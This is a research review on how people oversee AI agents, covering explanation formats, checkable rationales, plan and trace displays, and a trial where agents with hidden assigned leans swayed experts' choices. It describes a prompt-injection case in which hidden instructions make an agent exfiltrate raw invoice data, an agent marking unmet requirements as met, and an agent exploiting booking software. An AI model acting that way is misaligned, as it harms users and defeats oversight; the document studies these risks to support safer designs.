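Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of text that users of language models now see. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1 to problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They could follow an argument in physics, chemistry or mathematics but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

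| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

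In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the reasoning trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both. The two-sided arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

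The best format also depends on how often the agent is wrong. In this study half the answers were wrong, and readers of the trace and of the two-sided arguments each judged about 60% of answers correctly. If the agent had been right 80% of the time, by our formula the same readers would have judged 69% correctly with the trace and 65% with the two-sided arguments. Both are well below the 80% they could get by accepting every answer.

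Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments highest, calling them helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. However, DeepSeek V3 wrote those arguments after a different model, DeepSeek R1, had produced the answers.

People judged answers less accurately when they called the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they called the trace unhelpful. A company that improved its agent's rationales by asking users "Was this explanation helpful?" might therefore make the rationales more convincing without helping users find mistakes.

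In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against a document. Some had only the document, while others also had either relevant passages from it or a language model's explanation. Both aids made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. But people with the explanation relied on the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors. Those with the passages relied on it less, and tended towards underreliance. As in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, overall accuracy alone would not have shown the missed errors.

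Whether people notice a flaw in an explanation also depends on the type of flaw. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted flaws in a model's step-by-step reasoning and asked people to find them. People noticed contradictions and invented facts more readily than omissions. Those who noticed a flaw trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. The flaw in "because it is cheaper" is an omission, so users may well miss it.

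### Explanations that helped people reject bad advice

Some explanations have helped people resist wrong advice. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared two kinds of explanation in tasks where people predicted incomes or classified biographies. Explanations that pointed out the important features of a case made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations that used examples helped people when the AI was right and didn't reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. People who saw examples did better than people or the AI alone. An AI travel agent could show how often earlier passengers made the same connection, instead of just highlighting the word "connection".

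The experiment closest to an agent's plan is *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022). 105 people planned tasks in a simulated restaurant with a program that recommended one action at a time, sometimes a poor one. One group saw only the action, another also saw how it made later actions possible, and a third saw the subgoal it served. The paper gives an example of a subgoal explanation from car manufacturing, "Attach the lights to finish the internal assembly".

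People who saw the subgoals avoided more of the poor recommendations and performed better overall. They also did better after the program stopped giving recommendations, which suggests they had learned something about the task. The simplest explanations from CALO, the early office assistant, took much the same form. A person who knows the subgoal can check whether the action would achieve it, and how easily people can make such checks may explain much of the difference between helpful and unhelpful explanations. But the restaurant program's subgoals were real parts of its plan, whereas a language model could name a plausible subgoal for a bad action.

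### Fitting the explanation to the person

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues) tested whether people make better decisions when an assistant learns which explanations they like. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a picture with highlighted regions or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a cue that participants had learned to recognise, such as a mention of the weather.

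In a first study with 30 people, participants liked the sentences best and accepted fewer wrong suggestions with them than with the pictures. Decision trees were the least popular and took longest to read, but people who used them made fewer mistakes in a row. There was no sign that people performed best with the type of explanation they preferred.

A second study, with 60 people, compared several ways of choosing the type of explanation for each person. One version of the software followed the person's feedback about which types they wanted to see again. A balanced version also tracked which types led the person into mistakes. When it predicted that they were about to take a wrong turn, it gave more weight to the types that had worked for them. People accepted significantly more wrong suggestions from the version that followed only their preferences, even though they gave its explanations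 more positive feedback during the task.

However, the balanced version did not differ significantly from giving everyone sentences. It also needed to know the correct turn in order to tell when someone was about to make a mistake, and an assistant that knew the turn could just correct the suggestion. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and personalised only their form, so we don't know what would happen if a language model tailored the arguments themselves. Still, the study gives reason not to treat a user's approval of an explanation as evidence that it works.

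### Trust, acceptance and willingness to delegate

Many studies measure how people feel about a system instead of which decisions they accept. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 of these studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and the correlation doesn't show whether it does.

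UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the general explanation and to 4.33 with the specific one.

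The researchers attribute the increase in trust mainly to people feeling that the court respected them. This is a benefit, since someone who loses a case is owed an explanation. But people use appeals to correct wrong rulings, and the general explanation reduced their intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, even though it gave them no information about whether the court had decided their case correctly. To learn whether fewer appeals would be good or bad, the researchers would have needed to test both sound and unsound rulings and compare which ones people wanted to appeal. The participants were also only imagining a ruling, and people who have actually lost a case may behave differently.

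Explanations can also reduce acceptance. According to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, researchers at Macquarie and Monash universities ran an experiment with 1,107 delivery riders in which they varied how an AI system explained a fine. Some explanations stated only what had happened, while others added how the rider could have avoided the fine, such as by accepting only orders they could deliver on time. The explanations also differed in whether they cited the rider's own delivery, which was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late, or the general rule that riders pay for late deliveries.

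Telling riders how they could have avoided the fine made them more willing to accept it, and so did giving details of their own delivery. But when an explanation did both, riders resisted the decision. The researchers think the combination overloaded them. They found this only because they tested every combination, and might have recommended using both features if they had tested each one separately. The newspaper gives no effect sizes, and accepting a fine doesn't mean that the fine was correct. For a travel agent, the result is at most a reason to test a complete rationale instead of assuming that parts that help separately will also help together.

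Travellers may also find long explanations tiresome. Roy, Tehrani and Rasoolimanesh surveyed 421 Australian travellers and found that those who considered AI tools more transparent were less willing to delegate travel decisions to them. This held at every level, from designing a plan to making the final decision. The researchers think this is because people use AI to avoid the work of comparing options, so a long account of every flight and hotel "feels like homework". They recommend giving the essential information first and letting users ask for more.

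This advice is sensible, but the survey doesn't test it. It measured how transparent people thought the tools were, without varying what they saw. Cautious travellers may pay more attention to explanations, or a clear explanation may have shown people that a tool was unreliable, in which case their reluctance to delegate would be appropriate. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the length of the explanation at random and record how often travellers accepted good itineraries and bad ones.

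## Checkability: what a user can verify before approving

Suppose a program reports that a large maze has a way out. A user who sees only this answer has to solve the maze to check it. If the program also draws its route, the user can check the answer by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

### The argument from verification

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their argument has three premises:

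1. To do better than both the AI and themselves alone, people have to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.
2. Someone who can't verify an answer can only trust it blindly or ignore it.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't let anyone verify it.

If all three are true, most explanations won't help. In support, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not outperform the better of the person and the AI working alone. They did in the other eight. Five of those eight used explanations that allowed a check, such as a passage from a trusted source that stated the answer. In the remaining three, people who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score also outperformed both. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed a check when they already knew the results, so the list illustrates their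 theory more than it tests it.

The second premise is too strong. People shown confidence scores or examples of similar cases have outperformed the AI, although neither verifies an answer. Fok and Weld themselves point out that a person can learn where a program tends to fail, as photographers learn not to rely on automatic exposure in snow. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that an explanation seldom adds much to such clues unless it makes the answer easier to check.

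The third premise is better supported, because an accurate explanation may not show whether the answer is right. A program might call a film review positive and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The program did rely on that praise, but the review as a whole may still be negative. If a person notices that a reason is bad, the answer may still be right, so they have to solve the problem from scratch and save no time.

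For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. An explanation that the AI made up afterwards is still useful if it helps the person confirm the answer. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can do over time.

### What a check can establish

Even in the maze, checking a route for walls can prove that there is a way out but not that there is none, because another route may work if this one is blocked. A partial check may be enough. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the route would still save the person most of the work.

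They also imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which is closest. Drawing the route to one exit would no longer help much, because the person would have nothing to compare it with. They predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, though the person would still have to trust that each route was the shortest one to its exit.

If an agent recommends a £180 flight as the cheapest, the user can confirm the price in seconds from a link to the airline's page. But to check that no other flight is cheaper, the user needs the whole list of flights sorted by price, and some reason to think the list is complete.

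The claim that A carries a 12% risk of missing the meeting is much harder to check, and one trip can't confirm or refute it. Even if the risk is 12%, a user who takes A will arrive on time 88% of the time. For similar reasons, Fok and Weld object to judging people's reliance on an AI by results. If two loan applicants have identical details and only one repays, a user who followed the same advice about both would be judged right about one and wrong about the other.

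The agent can still help the user check most of the 12% estimate by showing where it came from. For example, it could say that the first flight arrived too late for the connection on 11 of the last 92 days, and link to the records. The user can then count the late arrivals and confirm that 11 out of 92 is about 12%. They still have to judge two assumptions, that future delays will resemble recent ones and that missing the connection means missing the meeting.

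### When people bother to check

A user who could check a proposal may still decide not to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer and risk a mistake, or put in the effort to verify it or do the task alone. They therefore expect people to check more often when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable.

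We can express the choice as a rough rule. A check is worthwhile if

chance that it reveals a mistake × amount saved by correcting the mistake > cost of the check

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the £180 fare excludes luggage, which would add £60. Following the fare link takes half a minute and saves the user 0.05 × £60 = £3 on average. Testing the 12% figure without the agent's sources might take an hour. If there is a 10% chance that this leads to a choice worth £50 more to the user, the average gain is £5, and many people would skip the check. If a large contract depended on the meeting, the hour could be worthwhile.

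Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants looked for which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. Showing participants the route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, because following a line took far less effort than solving the maze.

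The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than a drawn route, and did not reduce it compared with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. In another study, 114 people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent.

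These results support the cost-benefit account, but checking was unusually conclusive in the mazes because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. The rationale for a bad flight may contain only true statements. Still, the blue line suggests a use for software, which can detect a crossed wall without knowing the right exit. Software could similarly mark any claim in a rationale that has no matching entry in the action log.

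### A plan beforehand

Some agents show the user a plan before they start. The user can then object to the method, as the man whose agent exploited the gym's booking software might have done. But to approve a plan, the user has to predict how the agent will carry it out.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant in a simulated environment. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, and handled six everyday tasks, including booking a return flight from London to Amsterdam. The researchers picked three tasks for which the assistant's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could supervise its execution by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. Others could do both or neither.

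| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results without users' help | Correct results with users' help at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

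Among the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor its execution, at least 79% trusted each plan, although the plans' success rates ranged from 0% to 98%. In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out. The tutorial had explained this limit, but a reader could easily assume that a plan mentioning both exchanges would complete both.

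The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was sound, but while executing it the assistant usually selected an itinerary that didn't match the request, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading the plan. When people supervised the execution without editing the plan, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%.

Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct without users' help and 56% were correct with help at both stages, but the difference was not significant. Users repaired some of the currency plans, but their edits made the correct plans slightly worse on average. Helping also took more mental effort. According to the cost-benefit account, asking users to inspect every plan is a poor use of their attention if most plans are good and the serious mistakes come later.

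Professionals also accept plans without checking them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who used coding agents at work, most of them several times a week. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. They supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Reviewing the agents' code was difficult, so some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

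*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports another shortcut from these interviews. Developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The trip to Japan shows how this can go wrong. The interviews don't show how often agents departed from their plans or how many mistakes the developers missed as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

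### Traces and summaries afterwards

Once an agent has finished, it can show everything it did or just a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared these displays in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

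In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The trace contained the information, but participants found it long and repetitive. Some noticed warning signs and carried on, including one who saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

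The second study tried three shorter displays for tasks the agent had already finished. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps, and another was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the requirements and assumptions.

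These figures don't allow a fair comparison of the displays, because each display came with different tasks and participants made only 23 judgements of wrong answers per display. The reasons participants gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right website and looked up the price without showing that it read the wrong price. Yet participants felt lost when a display separated the answer from the process, and they opened the full trace most often when they had only the requirements and assumptions.

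For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the text and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half of them with this display and half with the ordinary one.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Trace with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
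| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48, which is weak evidence. The time saving is also uncertain because the study was so small. The increase in confidence is more worrying, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to it. A tick appeared whenever the trace recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent had not met it. The ticks therefore looked like an independent check but only repeated the agent's own account.

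Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. They would probably make less effort in daily life. One participant said she could check whether particular facts were right but not whether the agent's search was complete, a limit similar to the problem of the three exits.

### Approving an outcome instead of a step

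A request for approval usually describes only the agent's next step, so a user can approve a series of acceptable steps that lead to an unacceptable result. Suppose the user chooses Option A because it is £80 cheaper than Option B. The agent then asks separately to pay £180 for the flight, £45 for luggage, £20 for a seat and £70 for an airport hotel because A leaves early. Each request seems reasonable, but the total is £315. If B's £260 includes luggage and a seat, the user has approved the more expensive trip.

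*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about privacy. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and allowed the agent to send files, so the request looks harmless.

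The proposed display quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, file and recipient, and states the combined result in one sentence, with links to the events that support it. In this case, the result is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice data, and sending it would transfer that data to the auditor. The display leaves the user to judge whether this breaks the restriction.

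The sentence comes from separate monitoring software that never uses the agent's description of its work. The monitor records each action and which files the agent used to make other files. When the agent creates a file, the monitor assumes that the file may contain information from everything the agent read to make it. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. If its records are incomplete, it classifies the action as unknown rather than assuming the action is safe.

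Hossain and colleagues tested the display with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four versions. Each person made 12 decisions about requests involving email, shared documents or purchasing. Half the requests would have broken the user's rules.

| What people saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
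| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined result stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. A sentence stating the result was associated with a further drop of about eight percentage points in approvals of forbidden requests, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so we can't be confident that the sentence itself helped. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the stated result. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short for such cases.

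The volunteers always saw correct statements, so a separate test examined whether the monitor could produce them. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 legitimate actions. When the software blocked every action that the monitor classified as forbidden or unknown, violations by an agent running on a small Llama model fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks. The agent also completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had full records, but only 51 when the records were incomplete.

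This division of work makes sense when the user's rule is clear enough for software to apply. A program can reliably add up four payments and compare the total with £260. But a user who relies on the monitor's sentence needs to be able to check it too, and Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice when it is wrong.

### Can better displays keep people attentive?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to follow a large amount of rapidly changing information, judge each action as an expert would, and remember what the agent has already done. When they get many approval requests, they stop reading closely. As the agent does more of the work, users get less practice at it, so they are least prepared to step in when the agent fails. In 1983, Bainbridge called this the irony of automation.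 If developers train agents on approvals from inattentive users, the training may reinforce the mistakes those users missed.

The experiments with better displays don't refute this argument, because each tested people for only one session. A display that helps someone review 12 unfamiliar requests may not help after they have reviewed a thousand similar ones. Participants in the approval study also had a good reason to stay alert, because half of the requests were forbidden, a much higher share than in ordinary use.

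Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence that people take shortcuts than that they lose their skills by approving agents' proposals. Some of the evidence they cite for lost ability concerns other activities, such as writing essays with a language model. The cost-benefit account is another explanation for inattention. If an agent is rarely wrong, each check is less likely to reveal a mistake, so a sensible user checks less often without having lost any ability.

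The two explanations predict different results. If users have stopped checking because it isn't worth the effort, they should start again when the stakes rise or a check becomes easier, as people did when the reward for solving a maze correctly increased. If they have lost the necessary skill, a better display will help them much less. Researchers could separate these effects by following users for months, occasionally planting mistakes, and varying both the display and the stakes.

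Both explanations could be right in different settings. Comparing two fares takes no special skill, so the user of a travel-booking agent mainly needs an easy way to check and a reason to do it. A programmer who no longer writes code may be unable to recognise a subtle fault, however clearly the agent presents it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that employers preserve people's skills and rotate supervisory work, and that developers add deliberate pauses and better displays.

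### What to show first

The first thing a user sees should contain the facts most likely to change the decision, in a form they can check quickly. If the user asked for the cheapest flight with less than a 5% chance of missing the meeting, the agent might write:

> Approving this will book the 11:15 direct flight for £260, with no refund. You asked for the cheapest flight with less than a 5% chance of missing your meeting. The other flight costs £180, but it would have missed its connection on 11 of the last 92 days. I searched one travel site and did not look at trains. Both fares include a cabin bag only.

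The rationale starts with what approving will do and that the user can't undo it. It then quotes the user's own rule, so they don't have to remember it or rely on a paraphrase that favors the proposal. It describes the rejected flight because, as in the maze with three exits, the user can't tell whether a flight is the cheapest from one option. It ends with what the agent didn't search and what it assumed, which the user would be most likely to miss in a long trace.

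Each figure should link to its source, since a user is more likely to follow a link than to search a log for the fare. The complete list of flights, the delay records, the action log and the reasoning trace should be available on request. Most users won't open them for most bookings, but in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, every participant used the text of the trace at some point. Any ticks in the display should mark only claims that separate software has compared with the log.

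This order is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested the whole order. It also suits a decision like the flight better than a stream of small requests, where even five sentences would be too many. For small requests, software could apply the user's fixed limits and ask the user only when an action would exceed a limit or the records are incomplete.

The agent should show the user its plan before it starts work, when the user can still object to its method. Approving the plan shouldn't count as approving the purchase. Approval of the purchase should cover only the exact flight and price on the screen, so if the fare rises from £260 to £290 before the agent pays, it should ask again.

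## Judgement calls: when the agent's reasons replace the user's

A user who has set no rule for choosing a flight has to decide whether Option B's lower risk of missing the meeting, 2% instead of 12%, is worth another £80. If we ignore the connection and the early start, B is worth the extra money when

0.10 × cost of missing the meeting > £80

So B is the better choice only if missing the meeting would cost the user more than £800. A user who could join by video might put that cost at £200 and choose A, while one about to sign a large contract would choose B. The choice also depends on the user's *priors*, their beliefs before seeing the agent's evidence. A user who thinks recent delays overstate the danger and puts A's risk at 6% should pay for B only if missing the meeting would cost more than £2,000.

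This makes the flight a *judgement call*, a choice between defensible options. We can't score appropriate reliance here, because neither proposal is right or wrong in itself. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) points out that research on overreliance usually assumes a right answer, and that we know little about how experts respond to an agent's preferences when there isn't one.

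A reasonable standard is that the user's own values and priors should settle such choices, and that the user should know what influenced each one. The agent may still influence a choice, for example by reporting a strike at the connecting airport, which ought to change some users' minds. But if the facts stay the same and only the agent's preference changes, the user's choice shouldn't change with it. Users may also leave a choice to the agent, provided they realise they are doing so.

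### A trial with randomly assigned preferences

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts use agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, but the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

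The data described a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. This required them to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick reports that none of the participants guessed that the agent had an assigned *lean*.

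Participants chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each decision.

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
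| How to compare farms | By adjusted levels of productivity, or by changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

If the agents had had no influence, the match rate would have been about 50% whatever the participants preferred, because even if everyone had favoured yield per hectare, only about half of the agents would have argued for it. Since some choices would have matched anyway, the 86% match rate overstates the share that the agents decided. If the agent's lean decided a share *f* of the choices and had no effect on the rest, the expected match rate would be *f* + (1 − *f*)/2, which is 86% when *f* is 72%. This agrees with the paper's main estimate, that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it (p < 0.001).

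Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that, among participants who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. The comparison covers a minority of the decisions, because the agent gave its view first in 77% of cases.

### The final recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned to favour either extending or ending the service. When it favoured extending, 54% of participants recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. After adjusting for differences between participants, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that the p-value was 0.037 without the adjustment, and that both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the expected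 direction. Two-tailed p-values would be roughly twice as large, so neither would be below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The agent's lean might have mattered less here because there was less room for argument. By this point participants had their own estimate of the service's effect, and they could compare it with the productivity gain of about 3% to 4% that the cooperative's board had said it wanted. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The 23-point effect was not statistically significant either (p = 0.110).

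But the estimate itself depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of participants' recommendations from the leans on those decisions alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent could therefore affect the recommendation substantially without arguing for it, just as a series of acceptable approvals can add up to a trip the user would have rejected. Someone who wanted to keep control of the result would have to pay attention to the choice of measure, when its consequences were still hard to see.

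### Whose decision was it?

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced this 52% about as much as it influenced those who gave it more of the credit. KIberblick reports that participants who followed the agent's leaning every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

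When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, but this is weaker evidence of unawareness than it seems, because justifying a choice doesn't require saying where the reasons came from. A scientist defending a method wouldn't normally name the colleague who suggested it. The ownership ratings are more informative because participants were asked directly whose recommendation it was, and their answers bore little relation to how much the agent had influenced them.

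This pattern is older than AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The altered prices affected the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their own judgement. They resemble the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

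Experience may not protect people in the Anthropic trial's setting either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, states that the effect did not reliably vary with research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. But with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### How far the result extends

The trial used one task with synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had two years or less of analysis experience. Experts working in their own field might have firmer views about what to measure. Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had started, so the registration is a slightly weaker safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the results.

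The researchers also assigned the agents their preferences and made them argue for one side. An agent in ordinary use might mention both options or express a weaker preference, so its influence could be smaller. But it would probably still have a preference. KIberblick reports that without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Ordinary use could be worse than the trial in one respect. The trial used coin flips to give participants different leans, so their analyses still varied. If many teams instead use an agent with the same default preferences, their analyses will tend to agree, and readers may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers warn of such a false consensus, including in AI safety research.

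Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. We can't conclude that the agent prevented errors or saved time, because the 11 selected themselves and had less experience on average. But the figures do suggest that telling experts to work without agents might lead to more errors and slower work. We also can't use this group to learn what the other 50 would have chosen on their own.

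### Persuaded or deferring?

Participants in the trial may have heard good arguments and rightly accepted them. TecnoAndroid argues that someone who follows convincing, methodologically sound reasoning hasn't necessarily given up their intellectual independence. Both options were defensible, so an honest case for either would contain good reasons, and people who found those reasons convincing would naturally repeat them later.

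Research on persuasion makes this plausible. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The advantage seemed to come mainly from supplying more information faster. Coached human experts could match an AI system that was limited to human speed and message length. Analysts might similarly have changed their minds because the agent quickly gave them many relevant considerations, though even a large number of considerations can all favour one side.

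The other reading is that participants deferred to the agent. They took its position because it was available, and later used its arguments to defend a choice they hadn't weighed. KIberblick reports that participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions. It compares this to *anchoring*, the tendency of a first number or suggestion to pull later judgements towards it, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. Many participants probably had no view of their own when the agent gave its view.

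TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw them said "I don't know" far less often, and their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Since the answers were wrong, good reasons can't explain why people accepted them. However, people may defer more on factual questions they can't answer than on choices within their profession.

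Deferring to the agent can also be sensible when two options look equally good. Comparing them takes effort and gains little, so a busy analyst might accept the agent's suggestion. But this is easier to defend for an isolated choice that hardly affects the result than for four choices that together did much to determine the recommendation.

The random assignment doesn't tell us which reading is correct. People who weigh arguments carefully but hear only one side will tend to accept that side, whichever it is. KIberblick quotes the researchers as attributing the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and reports that it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. Three further experiments could help to separate the readings:

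| Change to the trial | Expected if arguments persuaded people | Expected if people deferred |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states a preference with no reasons or weak ones | They follow it much less often | They follow it almost as often |
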